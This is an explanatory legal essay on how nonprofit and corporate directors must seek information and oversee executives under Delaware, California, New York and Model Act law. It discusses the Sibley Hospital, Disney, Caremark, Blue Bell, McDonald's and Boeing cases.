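# Nonprofit directors' duty to stay informed and oversee powerful executives

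## What a charity's board is supposed to know

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It can earn money, but it must spend that money on the purposes in its founding documents and cannot pay dividends. When those purposes are charitable, such as running a hospital or paying for research, the corporation is a charity. Its board of directors, which is often unpaid and often meets only a few times a year, is legally responsible for what the charity does. Officers, above all the chief executive, run it from day to day. The directors therefore see little of the work they are responsible for, and much of what they know about it comes from the officers they are supposed to supervise.

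This weak point drew wide attention in November 2023, when the nonprofit board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. He was back within days. There is a fair amount of law on whether a board in that position has been wronged or has itself fallen short, though less than one might expect. Harvey (1984), in *The Public-Spirited Defendant and Others*, cited a count of about 27 nonprofit corporations for every 100 businesses in thirty states, and noted that court cases about nonprofits were far scarcer than that ratio would suggest. Harvey guessed that this was because most nonprofits are small and their volunteers may not want to spend money on a lawsuit that brings them nothing. Judges have filled the gap by borrowing from business cases, so some of the most important rulings for charity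 boards concern companies with shareholders.

### Directors, officers and the missing shareholders

Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a corporation's affairs to be managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors". The words "under the direction of" matter most, because boards aren't expected to run daily operations such as a hospital ward. The bylaws or a board resolution set the officers' duties, so a board can require the chief executive to tell it about every major step in advance. Section 141 also covers nonprofits, unless the corporation's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.

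*What Every Nonprofit Board Member Should Know* (Wexler and Warren, 2007), a guide for California directors, explains that a board may delegate authority but remains responsible for what the charity does or fails to do. It cites *Kennerson v. Burbank Amusement Co.*, a 1953 decision in which a California court struck down an arrangement that gave a manager complete control of a corporation's property, even though the manager had to submit periodic reports.

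In principle, shareholders watch a business's board and can vote directors out, sell their shares or sue. A charity has no shareholders. Many charities also have no members, and in some the directors are the only members, so the board in effect elects itself. Outside supervision falls mainly to the state attorney general. The California Attorney General (2022), in a brief to that state's supreme court, described the office's responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting the assets that public benefit corporations hold.

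One office cannot closely watch every charity's board. The Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court Review December 2022* (2022) quotes a California appeals court that cited nearly 114,000 registered charities, an unknown number of unregistered ones, and political reasons for not investigating respectable people.

The case behind both documents shows what can happen to a director who tries to do the job. Debra Turner sat on the board of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, which her late partner had founded. His trust, whose leftover assets were to go to the foundation, faced a threatened claim from a son he had disinherited. Turner was the only director who opposed a settlement, which came to $15 million including taxes. In May 2017 she sued her fellow directors. At the board election that November, the four defendants nominated and seconded one another, and no one nominated her. Two lower courts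 then held that she lost the right to sue when she lost her seat.

The California Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Guerrero (2023), in *Turner v. Victoria*, reasoned that the opposite rule would let accused directors end a lawsuit by removing the person who brought it, and would leave the attorney general to carry a burden that the court had recognised since 1964 that one office could not carry alone. As the opinion sets out, those who may sue in California over a breach of charitable trust include:

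- the corporation itself, or a member suing in its name;
- any officer or director;
- a person with a property or contractual interest in the assets;
- the attorney general, or a private person to whom the attorney general grants permission (a "relator").

Donors and the public are not on the list as such. In practice, a charity's own directors are often best placed to enforce its rules, but they can only act on what they know.

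### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

Directors owe the corporation two basic duties. The duty of care requires them to act with the attention and inquiry of a reasonably careful person in the same position. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the organisation's interests before their own. A charity's interests are its purposes, so the board needs to know whether the charity is still doing what it exists to do, and healthy accounts show very little about that. Some New York judges speak of a separate "duty of obedience" to the mission, though Mann's *Nonprofit Governance* notes that not every authority treats it as a duty of its own.

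Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors who made a decision acted on an informed basis, in good faith and without a conflict of interest. The decision stands, even if it turned out badly, unless a challenger can overcome that presumption. Mann, a former head of the New York attorney general's Charities Bureau, notes that New York courts apply the rule to nonprofits, but not in cases of bad faith, self-dealing or conflicts of interest.

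The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions but does much less for directors who were not paying attention. This distinction appears in an official comment on an earlier edition of the Model Nonprofit Corporation Act, a template that the American Bar Association publishes for state legislatures. The South Carolina Legislature printed the comment beside its own statute. According to the comment, a "business" judgment rule might look odd in a nonprofit, but it should cover any discretionary vote, even on which play a theatre puts on or which animals a zoo keeps. On the Act's own shield against liability, the comment quotes its counterpart for business corporations, which says that the shield covers any conscious consideration of a matter, including a choice to do nothing, to delegate, or to leave the matter off the agenda. The shield does not cover a director who never considered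 something that the circumstances obliged him to consider.

If a board hears about a risky new product and approves it, it has made a decision, and the business judgment presumption applies. If the board never hears about the product, it has made no decision about it. But if the directors had earlier deliberately left product launches to management, that was a decision, and the question becomes whether the delegation was reasonable. Whether the minutes contain any record of the delegation can matter a great deal.

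Carelessness is also different from bad faith, which means knowingly ignoring a duty. A director who skims a report and misses a warning is careless, but one who reads the warning, knows it calls for action and does nothing is acting in bad faith. The American Law Institute is a body of judges, lawyers and academics that restates the law. Its *Tentative Draft No. 1* (2022) on corporate governance treats good faith as part of the duty of loyalty, whereas the institute's earlier principles put it under the duty of care. Delaware judges also treat it as part of loyalty, and in the *Caremark* line of cases they have worked out when a failure to monitor amounts to bad faith. The classification matters because the consequences of disloyalty are much harder for directors to escape than those of carelessness.

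Disputes about an uninformed board come down to some mix of three questions:

1. Did the directors seek the information?
2. Did the executive supply it?
3. Could the directors rely on what they received?

Fault may lie with the chief executive alone or with the directors as well. A chief executive who conceals a deal may have breached the duty of candour, which requires giving the board the material facts without being asked, while directors who asked sensible questions and got false answers have done nothing wrong. If the executive concealed the deal and the directors never asked, both are at fault.

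### The duty to ask

Section 5231 of the California Corporations Code requires a director to act in good faith, in what the director believes to be the corporation's best interests, and with the care that a person of ordinary prudence would take in the same role, "including reasonable inquiry". Under the next subdivision, directors may rely on reports from officers, lawyers, accountants and committees, but only "after reasonable inquiry when the need therefor is indicated by the circumstances", and not if they know something that makes the reliance unwarranted. Together, these provisions let a director take an ordinary report at face value until something looks wrong. A director who meets the whole standard has no liability under the section, even if the charity's purpose suffered, though separate rules cover self-dealing.

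New York's version, section 717 of the Not-for-Profit Corporation Law (*Duty of directors, officers and key persons*), is shorter and does not use the word "inquiry". It requires good faith and the care of an ordinarily prudent person in a like position. A director still loses the protection of relying on a report if he or she knows the report is unreliable. Mann quotes a commentator, Fishman, who in 1987 found the section's general wording too vague to offer much guidance but still drew from it a duty to create "internal information systems" and to act as a check on management. The section also covers powerful executives, because it holds officers, and "key persons" who have comparable influence without the title, to the same standard as directors.

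The current wording of section 8.30 of the Model Act is in force in several places, including the District of Columbia (D.C. Code, *Standards of conduct for directors*) and Alabama (Alabama Code section 10A-3A-8.30). It applies the duty of care to both parts of the board's work, making decisions and overseeing. Directors must use care in "becoming informed" before a decision and in "devoting attention" to oversight, even when the agenda has nothing for them to decide.

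The same section adds a duty that the California and New York sections lack. A director who knows something material to the board's decisions or oversight, and knows that the others do not, must tell them unless the director reasonably believes that disclosure would break the law, an enforceable promise of confidentiality or a professional ethics rule. Washington's legislature enacted the same duty in 2021, in the Revised Code of Washington's *Standards of conduct for directors*. Many chief executives also sit on the board, so the duty applies to them as directors, whatever their employment contract provides. It also applies to an outside director who has heard a troubling rumour. In California or New York, a lawyer could probably get to a similar result through the general duties of care and loyalty, but would have to argue for it because the statute does not state it.

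The older official comment that South Carolina printed describes reasonable inquiry more concretely than any of the statutes. Directors must attend meetings, read what they receive, and request enough information to do their work. They must look into the facts when there is a known problem or when a report "on its face does not make sense". To rely on a report, a director must have read it, heard it presented, or evaluated it in some other way. Courts may consider that directors are unpaid, but volunteers may not ignore their responsibilities for that reason. Directors who are also employees should understand the organisation better than the others, because the volunteers rely on them.

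All of this works best when the board actually receives information. A strange figure in a report can prompt a question, but a prudent person may take a long time to notice that a report was never sent. This problem is the hardest part of the subject, and the wording of the statutes does not settle it. Fishman's point about information systems therefore matters more than it first appears to, because a board that has decided in advance what it must receive, and when, can at least notice when something is missing.

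### The right to look

Directors can examine a charity's records without waiting for management to send them. Section 6334 of the California Corporations Code gives every director of a public benefit corporation the "absolute right at any reasonable time" to inspect and copy all its books, records and documents, and to inspect its physical property. The right is slightly less than absolute, because a judge may attach conditions when a director goes to court to enforce it, as the law firm Berding & Weil notes in *When Absolute Is Not*.

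Under section 220(d) of the Delaware Code, a director may examine the corporation's books and "other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to the position of director. If management refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, where the corporation has to prove that the purpose is improper. A stockholder who wants more than the stock ledger or a list of stockholders has to prove a proper purpose. Since a 2025 amendment, the stockholder can normally get only a defined set of documents, such as minutes, board materials and three years of annual financial statements.

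The Delaware law firm Morris James describes a director's access to information as "virtually unfettered" and ties it to the duties that directors owe. That link weakens the excuse "we were not told". A director who could have obtained the contract, the safety report or the list of the chief executive's investments by asking has little basis for complaining that nobody volunteered it, at least once there was a reason to ask.

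A right to inspect records is of little use to a director who doesn't suspect there is anything to find, and it doesn't cover a plan that exists only in conversation. Charities that work through a subsidiary company may face a further gap. Delaware's section 220 expressly gives stockholders access to some subsidiary records, but its subsection on directors does not mention subsidiaries, and California's section 6334 refers only to the corporation of which the person is a director. On the wording alone, a director of the parent charity has a less certain claim to the subsidiary's files, where the important facts are likely to be. The inspection right is a good reason to fault a board that did nothing about a warning, but a much weaker reason to fault one that had no warning.

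### Delaware charities in California, and who pays

Many charities incorporate in one state and operate in another. Courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs, including its directors' duties, so Delaware law mainly governs those matters for a Delaware nonprofit with offices in San Francisco, such as OpenAI's. Delaware has no statute setting out the duty of care as California's section 5231 does; its judges have developed the duty case by case. California's attorney general still supervises charitable assets in the state and the people who control them, so such a charity must deal with the attorneys general of both states.

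Directors who breach their duty do not always have to pay damages. Under section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation*, a certificate of incorporation may free directors from paying damages for careless breaches, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of law. The Delaware Code's *Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2024) extends this provision to nonprofits. Volunteer-protection statutes also protect unpaid directors. Mann cites one of them, New York's section 720-a, as an example of laws that limit suits by outsiders to gross negligence or intentional harm.

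A California judge may remove a director for a breach of duty, including the duty of care, even if the director owes no money. A Delaware clause limiting liability protects officers less than directors because it cannot cover claims that the corporation itself brings against an officer, including the chief executive.

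## Sibley Hospital: relying on a trusted treasurer

In 1960 the board of Sibley Memorial Hospital, a Methodist charity in Washington, D.C., rewrote its bylaws because it was putting up a new building and expected its business to grow. The new bylaws called for 25 to 35 trustees, as the hospital called its directors, who would meet at least twice a year. An Executive Committee would act for them between meetings. A new Finance Committee would review the budget and report how much cash the hospital could invest, and a new Investment Committee would supervise the investing. The board elected members to the Finance and Investment Committees every year, but neither committee met until 1971.

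In practice, two trustees who were also officers ran the hospital, Dr. Orem as administrator and Mr. Ernst as treasurer. Some patients eventually sued nine trustees and six financial institutions over the hospital's finances. Judge Gesell heard the case, *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School for Deaconesses & Missionaries* (1974), in federal court without a jury, and five of the trustees were still defendants at trial. Wexler and Warren call his decision a leading case on the limits of delegation, but it is one trial judge's ruling under District of Columbia law, and courts elsewhere are free to disagree.

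### The account that paid no interest

Ernst could move money between banks and buy or sell securities without consulting any other trustee. In 1971 the hospital had nearly $4 million available to invest. More than a third was in checking accounts, compared with about $135,000 in securities and $311,000 in Treasury bills. One checking account, which Ernst kept alternately at two Washington banks, paid no interest and usually held more than $250,000. Gesell puts its peak at nearly $1 million in one passage and at more than $1 million in another.

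Ernst had died in October 1972, so nobody could ask him why. Gesell mentioned a suggestion that the Depression had made Ernst cautious. Ernst also seems to have favoured banks that held the hospital's mortgage and had Sibley trustees on their boards.

The trustees could read a yearly audit, and the Executive Committee had to approve each new bank account. But by their own testimony, they routinely approved whatever Ernst recommended, rarely examined the audits closely, and left investment to him because they assumed he was the expert. Several recalled that he treated their suggestions as "interference", but none of them pressed the point.

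Orem died in 1968, and the other trustees slowly became more involved. After disagreements between Ernst and the hospital's comptroller ended with the comptroller's discharge, the board's chairman, Stacy Reed, finally activated the two committees in the fall of 1971. This helped less than it might have, because Ernst chaired the Finance Committee, sat on the Investment Committee, and several times flatly refused to answer other trustees' questions. According to Gesell, the board took on a recognisable supervisory role only after Ernst died.

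### Trustee or director?

The patients accused the trustees of mismanagement, "nonmanagement" and self-dealing. How strictly a court should judge the trustees depended on whether they were more like trustees of a trust or directors of a business. Gesell found the law unsettled because a charitable corporation is not quite a trust or a business. The hospital's use of the word "trustee" did not settle the question.

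A trustee in the strict sense, who manages property for someone else's benefit, is liable for simple negligence and may not delegate investment decisions, even to a committee of fellow trustees. A business director is often liable only for gross negligence, and may delegate investments to colleagues, officers or outsiders while keeping general supervision over them. Gesell thought the difference might reflect little more than workload, since a trustee often has only a fund to manage and can give it time and skill, whereas a director has many other responsibilities.

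He chose the corporate standard because directors of a large charity do virtually the same job as directors of a business. A charity's board may therefore leave investment decisions to a committee if all the directors check the committee's work from time to time. He described the care required as "ordinary and reasonable", which sounds stricter than a rule against gross negligence, and he did not really reconcile the two. The District's legislature has since sided with him on the choice of standard, and the D.C. Code now provides that a nonprofit's director is not a trustee of the corporation or its property.

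Gesell held that Sibley's trustees had breached their duty even under the corporate rules, which do not allow directors to abdicate their supervisory role entirely. Directors are at fault for nonmanagement if they fail to get the information they need to supervise investment policy, or if they consistently miss the meetings that consider it. The trustees mainly argued that they had trusted Ernst's expertise. Gesell accepted that directors may do so, but he called such reliance "a tool for interpreting the delegate's reports" and said it did not excuse ignoring reports or doing without them. A trustee who respected Ernst could have accepted his explanation for holding so much cash, but only after finding out how much cash there was.

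Gesell held that a director whose failure to supervise lets an officer's negligence go unchecked has committed an independent wrong against the corporation. This differs from an employer's liability for an employee's mistake, which can arise even if the employer did nothing wrong. The patients complained mainly that the trustees did not know what Ernst was doing. Under Gesell's rule, they did not have to prove that the trustees knew about it or gained from it.

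### No conspiracy, but several breaches

The patients also alleged that the trustees on trial, each of whom held a position with at least one of the financial institutions, had all conspired to enrich themselves by leaving the hospital's money idle. Gesell rejected this for lack of proof. Ernst alone had controlled the investments, and there was no evidence that the institutions had discussed Sibley's business with one another. When the board's inquiries exposed Ernst's policy, the trustees cut the bank deposits, which conspirators would have been unlikely to do. Some trustees had organised the group of local banks that gave the hospital its mortgage, but the terms were fair.

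The supervision claim succeeded against all five. Four of them had repeatedly accepted election to the Investment Committee without objecting that it never met. The fifth, Jones, belonged to the Finance Committee, which was just as inactive. Several of the others said they had not convened the Investment Committee partly because the Finance Committee had not reported any funds to invest. Three of the five also served on the Executive Committee and testified that they had not learned enough to vote intelligently on new bank accounts.

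Gesell also found self-dealing. All five had at some point approved business between the hospital and an institution in which they had an interest. Most of these votes were minor, with one interested trustee joining a dozen others to open an account, but a few were harder to excuse. One trustee, Ferris, urged the small Investment Committee to hire the investment firm he chaired, though the patients conceded that its fee was fair. Another, Smith, personally negotiated the interest rate on a $230,000 deposit at the savings and loan association where he was president. Gesell nevertheless attributed the real harm, the excessive deposits, mainly to the failure to supervise.

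The banks escaped liability, partly because each saw only its own accounts. The patients also argued that a bank should be treated as knowing whatever a Sibley trustee on its board knew. But those trustees had breached their duty by not knowing about Ernst's policy, so they had no knowledge of it to attribute to the bank.

### What the judge ordered

The patients asked Gesell to remove the trustees, order an accounting, award damages and bar the hospital from dealing with firms connected to its board. He refused every request. On damages, he cited earlier rulings about the kind of class action the patients could bring, so his refusal does not mean that negligent charity directors never have to pay. He thought removal would be unduly harsh because the five trustees were a small minority of a board that shared much of the blame, and they were nearing the end of long service. The hospital had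 also largely corrected its practices, nobody had committed fraud or profited personally, and the legal question was new in the District. He added that Sibley was a well-run hospital with low costs and superior patient care.

The orders he did make were mostly about information:

- The board had to adopt a written policy on cash and investments and review the hospital's holdings against it periodically.
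- Each trustee had to disclose in writing any affiliation with a financial institution that did business with the hospital, and update the disclosure every quarter.
- For five years, the treasurer had to send every trustee, at least a week before each regular board meeting, a detailed statement of the hospital's business with institutions linked to its trustees or officers.
- For the same period, the auditors had to summarise that business in the annual audit, which any patient could inspect.
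- Every current trustee, and every new one for five years, had to read the opinion and the order.

The remedy was very light as punishment, but it was well suited to fixing the problem, particularly the requirement that trustees receive the treasurer's statement a week before a meeting. Under the old arrangement, a trustee had to become suspicious of Ernst before asking him anything. Under the new one, a trustee could see that the statement hadn't arrived.

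### The reliance defence

Directors in the position of Sibley's trustees would now point to a statute. DeVito (2025), in *What Directors Need to Know About the Duty of Care*, a guide for religious nonprofits, notes that most states have one protecting nonprofit directors who rely on experts, though some limit it to experts the organisation has actually retained. The statutes usually cover reports by officers and board committees too. Their wording differs, but the protection generally has four conditions:

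1. There was an actual report or other information, and the director made use of it.
2. The director acted in good faith.
3. The director reasonably believed that the source was competent, or, for a board committee, that it merited confidence.
4. The director knew nothing that made reliance unwarranted.

Sibley's trustees would have had trouble meeting the first condition. Two committees never met, so they produced no reports, and the trustees could hardly claim to have relied on audits whose investment sections they had ignored. On the fourth condition, the official comment printed by the South Carolina Legislature adds that a director who is suspicious, or has a reasonable basis to be, must inquire further before relying on the report.

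Delaware's version, section 141(e) of the Delaware Code, sounds the most generous. Directors who rely in good faith on the corporation's records, or on information from its officers, employees or committees, are "fully protected". The requirements of reasonable belief in the source's competence and reasonable care in selecting the source seem, from the grammar, to apply only to outside advisers. The section has no separate clause about inquiry or unwarranted reliance, so any such limits have to come from the words "in good faith". However, the Court of Chancery has limited the full protection to directors who have no personal interest in the matter and face a claim about their care.

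Section 5231(b) of the California Corporations Code requires a director to believe that the particular officer is reliable and competent in the matters presented, and to inquire when circumstances call for it. Section 717(b) of the New York Not-for-Profit Corporation Law requires good faith and ordinary care in relying on others. It protects officers as well as directors, so a chief executive in New York can rely on the finance department's figures. In both states, directors may rely on a board committee only if they do not serve on it, so the members of Sibley's Investment Committee could not have used reliance on that committee as a defense.

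The Model Act has much the same conditions. Under the version printed in South Carolina's *Journal of the House of Representatives*, creating a committee and delegating authority to it do not by themselves satisfy a director's duty of care. The Vermont Legislature made the reliance defence easier to defeat by adding that a director also lacks good faith if he or she has "a substantial reason to believe" that reliance is unwarranted.

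The newer Model Act wording in the D.C. Code is more lenient toward directors in one respect. It lets them rely on a delegate's performance as well as on a delegate's reports, even if the board delegated the work only "informally by course of conduct", which fairly describes how Ernst came to control Sibley's money. A trustee sued today could argue that the board had given him the job by long custom and was entitled to assume he was doing it. The argument would probably fail for the committee members, who knew they were not holding the meetings the bylaws required. It might be more likely to succeed for a trustee who sat on neither committee.

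### Defeating the defence: *Brehm v. Eisner*

In 1995 the board of The Walt Disney Company approved a contract to hire Michael Ovitz as the company's president. Ovitz was a Hollywood talent broker and a friend of the chief executive, Michael Eisner. If Disney dismissed Ovitz early through no fault of his own, he would receive his remaining salary, $10 million, another $7.5 million for each year left on the contract, and immediate rights to 3 million stock options. He left after about 14 months with a package worth more than $140 million, according to the stockholders who sued. Graef Crystal, a pay expert who had advised the board, said afterwards that nobody had added up the cost of an early exit and that he wished they had.

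In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court had to decide, in effect, whether directors can rely on a report for something the report leaves out. Chief Justice Veasey wrote that before directors decide, they must consider the material facts that are reasonably available, though not every fact, and that they breach this duty only if they are grossly negligent. The cost of dismissing Ovitz was plainly material, and somebody could have calculated it from the information at hand. A lower court had thought it enough that Crystal did not consider the figure critical, but Veasey found that reasoning too simple.

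Even so, the stockholders lost that round. The board had consulted an expert, the law presumed that it had relied on him properly, and his later regrets did not rebut the presumption. To get past section 141(e), Veasey wrote, a complaint would have to allege specific facts showing, for example, that:

- the directors did not actually rely on the expert;
- they did not do so in good faith;
- they did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence;
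- the corporation chose the expert carelessly, and the directors were to blame for that;
- the missing subject was material, reasonably available and so obvious that overlooking it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert did or didn't advise;
- the decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

The point about obvious subjects matters most for a board whose managers have withheld information from it. It means an adviser's silence does not always protect the directors, but the standard is hard to meet. The court let the stockholders file a new complaint, which a judge allowed to proceed in 2003, as the Delaware Supreme Court recounted in *In re The Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation*. The directors won the 37-day trial that followed and the appeal in 2006.

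Delaware directors have lost on similar grounds. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Trans Union's board approved the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting at which it first heard of the buyer. According to *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*, a commentary on the case, the directors relied solely on the chief executive's account of the deal, and the court held them personally liable for gross negligence. Disney's board, by contrast, had an outside adviser, and the stockholders could not show that it had reason to think he had missed anything.

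### A summary with something missing

Suppose a food bank's finance director sends the board a two-page summary of a proposed loan for a new warehouse. The summary gives the amount, interest rate and monthly payment, but omits a clause that lets the lender demand full repayment if the food bank's cash falls below $2 million. A board member reads the summary, asks whether the payments fit the budget, gets a sensible answer and votes yes. A year later, the food bank's cash falls below that level and the lender demands full repayment.

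If the board member had no reason to doubt the finance director, the defence should hold under any of these statutes. The board member read a report from the right officer, and nothing in it looked wrong. A challenger's best argument would be that the missing subject was obvious, because anyone borrowing that much should ask what happens if things go badly. A court might take this seriously if the loan was large enough to ruin the charity. Otherwise the fault lies with the finance director, who left the clause out of the report.

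Now suppose that, a month before the vote, the auditor had told this board member that the finance director left a pending lawsuit out of last year's report to the board. In California the warning calls for reasonable inquiry, and a board member who makes none loses the defence. The board member would also struggle to claim to have believed that the finance director was reliable. New York's requirement of ordinary care probably leads to the same result, even though the board member does not actually know that the loan summary is incomplete. In Vermont the warning may well count as a substantial reason to believe that the summary is incomplete. The result in Delaware is harder to predict, because section 141(e) does not mention inquiry. Forgetting the auditor's remark would be careless, possibly grossly so, but remembering it and deciding not to ask would be much closer to bad faith.

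The board member could simply ask for the loan agreement, or ask the charity's lawyer whether the summary leaves out anything important. If the finance director then supplied a doctored copy that would fool a careful reader, the board member would probably be protected again because they had inquired. The rest of the board, who never heard the auditor's remark, would keep their protection throughout, because the defence depends on what each director knows. In the District of Columbia, though, the board member would normally have to pass the warning on to the others, who could then no longer take the summary on trust.

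## Caremark: the monitoring duty of business directors and its reach to charities

Directors who never received a report cannot use the reliance defence, so the question is whether they should have arranged to get one. Delaware's main authority on this for three decades was *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), in which the state's supreme court wrote that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing. That changed with *Caremark* (1996), a case about payments to doctors.

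### The Caremark settlement

*In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Chancellor Allen, 1996) concerned a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Much of its income came from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, and federal law forbids paying anyone to refer their patients. Caremark also paid doctors for consulting, research and monitoring patients, and some of those doctors prescribed its products. The contracts were not illegal in themselves, but they could easily hide kickbacks. In August 1994 a federal grand jury charged the company with paying a Minneapolis doctor more than $1.1 million over several years to distribute its growth hormone. According to the indictment, he did virtually none of the work in his 1991 consulting agreement. Caremark eventually pleaded guilty to mail fraud, and its fines, damages and reimbursements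 totalled roughly $250 million.

Stockholders sued the directors on the company's behalf to recover the money. The two sides agreed to a settlement in which the directors would pay nothing and the company would set up a compliance committee and tighten some of its rules. Allen only had to decide whether the settlement was fair. He approved it, mainly because he thought the claims "extremely weak". Lawyers had told the directors that the contracts were lawful. The company had a guide to such contracts that lawyers reviewed almost every year, a confidential ethics hotline, and an outside auditor that had found no material weakness in its controls.

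Allen nevertheless used the case to explain what a board must do. He doubted that the supreme court had meant in 1963 that boards need no reporting system, and he was confident it would not say so in 1996. In takeover decisions since then, including *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the court had taken the board's role very seriously. Section 141 of the Delaware Code gives the board a supervisory role, which it cannot perform without timely information. Federal sentencing guidelines adopted in 1991 had also raised the penalties for corporate crime but offered lower ones to organisations with programmes to detect it, so a sensible director would want such a programme.

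Allen concluded that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the corporation has an information and reporting system that they consider adequate. How detailed it should be is a matter of business judgment, and he accepted that no system would prevent every violation or stop senior officers from ever misleading the board. Directors could be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reasonable system. Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. *Caremark's Butterfly Effect* (Aneiros and Woody, 2023) describes the duty he set out as a minimum standard for compliance and monitoring.

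### *Stone v. Ritter*: two ways to fail

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). The bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions connected with a fraud. The stockholders lost, since the bank had compliance staff who reported to the board, and the directors had no warning that these arrangements were failing. The court held that directors breach their duty to monitor in either of two situations:

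- **No system.** They "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls".
- **Ignored red flags.** They had a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", and so cut themselves off from news of problems that needed their attention.

In both situations, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. According to *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025), bad faith is the standard for every type of oversight claim, and judges infer the directors' state of mind. McLaughlin and McGovern (2020) note that the standard is meant to protect directors who make a good-faith effort to monitor legal compliance.

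Allen had discussed oversight as part of the duty of care. *Stone* placed it under loyalty, so a clause that shields directors from damages for carelessness does not cover it. The move also means that plaintiffs cannot prove a *Caremark* claim by showing carelessness, even gross carelessness. A board that runs a mediocre monitoring system in good faith has met the duty.

### Blue Bell: warnings that stopped with the managers

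*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream. In 2015 a listeria outbreak traced to its products killed three people. Blue Bell recalled everything it had made, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workers. A stockholder used the right to inspect corporate records to obtain the board's minutes, and based much of the lawsuit on what was missing from them:

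- The board had no committee responsible for food safety.
- No rule required managers to tell the board about food-safety problems, and the board had no schedule for discussing the subject.
- Managers had received reports of contamination in the years before the deaths, but the minutes did not show that they passed them on.
- The managers did pass on some favourable information about food safety.

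The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, and the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated it. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food-safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Chief Justice Strine rejected this argument because managers' dealings with inspectors did not give the board a way to monitor food safety. Because Blue Bell sold a single food product, food safety was "mission critical", and the board had to make some effort to oversee it. If *Caremark* means anything, he wrote, a board "must make a good faith effort to exercise its duty of care".

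*Marchand* matters to any board whose executives keep bad news to themselves. It didn't help Blue Bell's directors that nobody had told them about the listeria, because on the facts alleged they had never arranged for anyone to tell them. The case later settled, so no court found after a trial that they had acted in bad faith.

The outcome would probably have been different if the board had required a monthly food-safety report and the managers had removed the bad results from it. The directors would have had a monitoring system but no warning that it was failing, and the managers would have been mostly to blame. Four years later, Delaware's judges addressed managers' own duty to monitor.

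### McDonald's: officers must monitor and report

David Fairhurst was the global head of human resources at McDonald's from 2015 to 2019. Stockholders alleged that he let a culture of sexual harassment grow, ignored signs of it, and harassed employees himself. He argued that only directors have a duty of oversight. Vice Chancellor Laster rejected this in January 2023 in *In re McDonald's Corp. Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, reasoning that officers owe the corporation the same basic duties as directors and are often better placed to see trouble because they work there every day.

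An officer's duty usually covers their own area. The head of human resources, for example, must have a reasonable way to learn about harassment, and must deal with warning signs or report them to a superior or the board. A chief executive's area is the whole company. Laster added that a sufficiently serious warning might oblige an officer to speak up even about another department. *2024 Caremark Developments*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, treats reporting red flags upward as the essence of the officer's duty. As with directors, a plaintiff must show bad faith.

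In a second ruling that March, Laster dismissed the claim against the directors of McDonald's. He accepted that they had known about the harassment problem, but they had responded with measures such as new policies and training. He wrote that the law presumes an officer or director chooses a response to a red flag loyally and in good faith. The dismissal also ended the case against Fairhurst, because without a valid claim against the directors, the board could decide for itself whether the company should sue him.

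Under the two rulings, an executive who knows about a serious problem and deliberately keeps it from the board may be disloyal, but a board that hears about the problem has wide freedom in how it responds. A charity board that receives a warning therefore has a strong reason to record its response, even if that response is modest.

### Law-breaking and business risk

*Caremark* claims are mostly about lawbreaking. Directors may take commercial risks, even foolish ones, but they may not knowingly let the corporation break the law, even for profit. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, the Court of Chancery refused to treat a failure to foresee a market collapse as a failure to monitor. It reasoned that hindsight makes it hard for judges to assess whether a risk was reasonable. A later Chancery opinion described business risks as "shades of gray" and legal compliance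 risks as "black and white".

*Caremark Developments* (2024), from Skadden, a law firm that often advises boards, similarly divides recent claims into failures to oversee business risk and failures to oversee violations of the law. It calls the latter *Massey* claims, after a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company where an explosion had killed 29 miners. Stockholders alleged that the chief executive dominated the board and knowingly flouted mine-safety laws. A judge found it reasonable to think that the people in charge had, in effect, made law-breaking part of the business.

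The line between legal risk and business risk is not always clear. When criminals steal a company's data, failing to take security measures that a regulation required is a legal matter, but otherwise how much to spend on security is a business decision. In 2022 a Chancery judge dismissed a claim of the second kind. The judge could imagine an extreme case in which directors were liable for neglecting a business risk in bad faith, but knew of no Delaware decision that had gone that far. Judges have also described red flags as signs that the company was breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", and the quoted words seem to leave room for disasters that involve no crime.

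### Boeing's door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet, injuring eight people. Factory workers had removed four bolts while repairing rivets and had not put them back. Nobody had recorded the removal or inspected the work. Stockholders sued 25 current and former directors and officers. The court dismissed the case on August 13, 2026 (*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, Zurn 2026).

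Boeing stockholders had sued in the same court before, after two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. They accused the board of failing to oversee aircraft safety, and Zurn let the central claim go ahead in 2021. That suit ended in a $237.5 million settlement and a new board committee on aerospace safety. By the time of the door-plug accident, the board discussed safety at every meeting, the committee had met many times, and managers sent both regular reports. The stockholders in the later suit therefore could not say that Boeing had no system. They argued instead that the reports contained "dozens" of red flags, and spent 95 pages of their complaint describing them.

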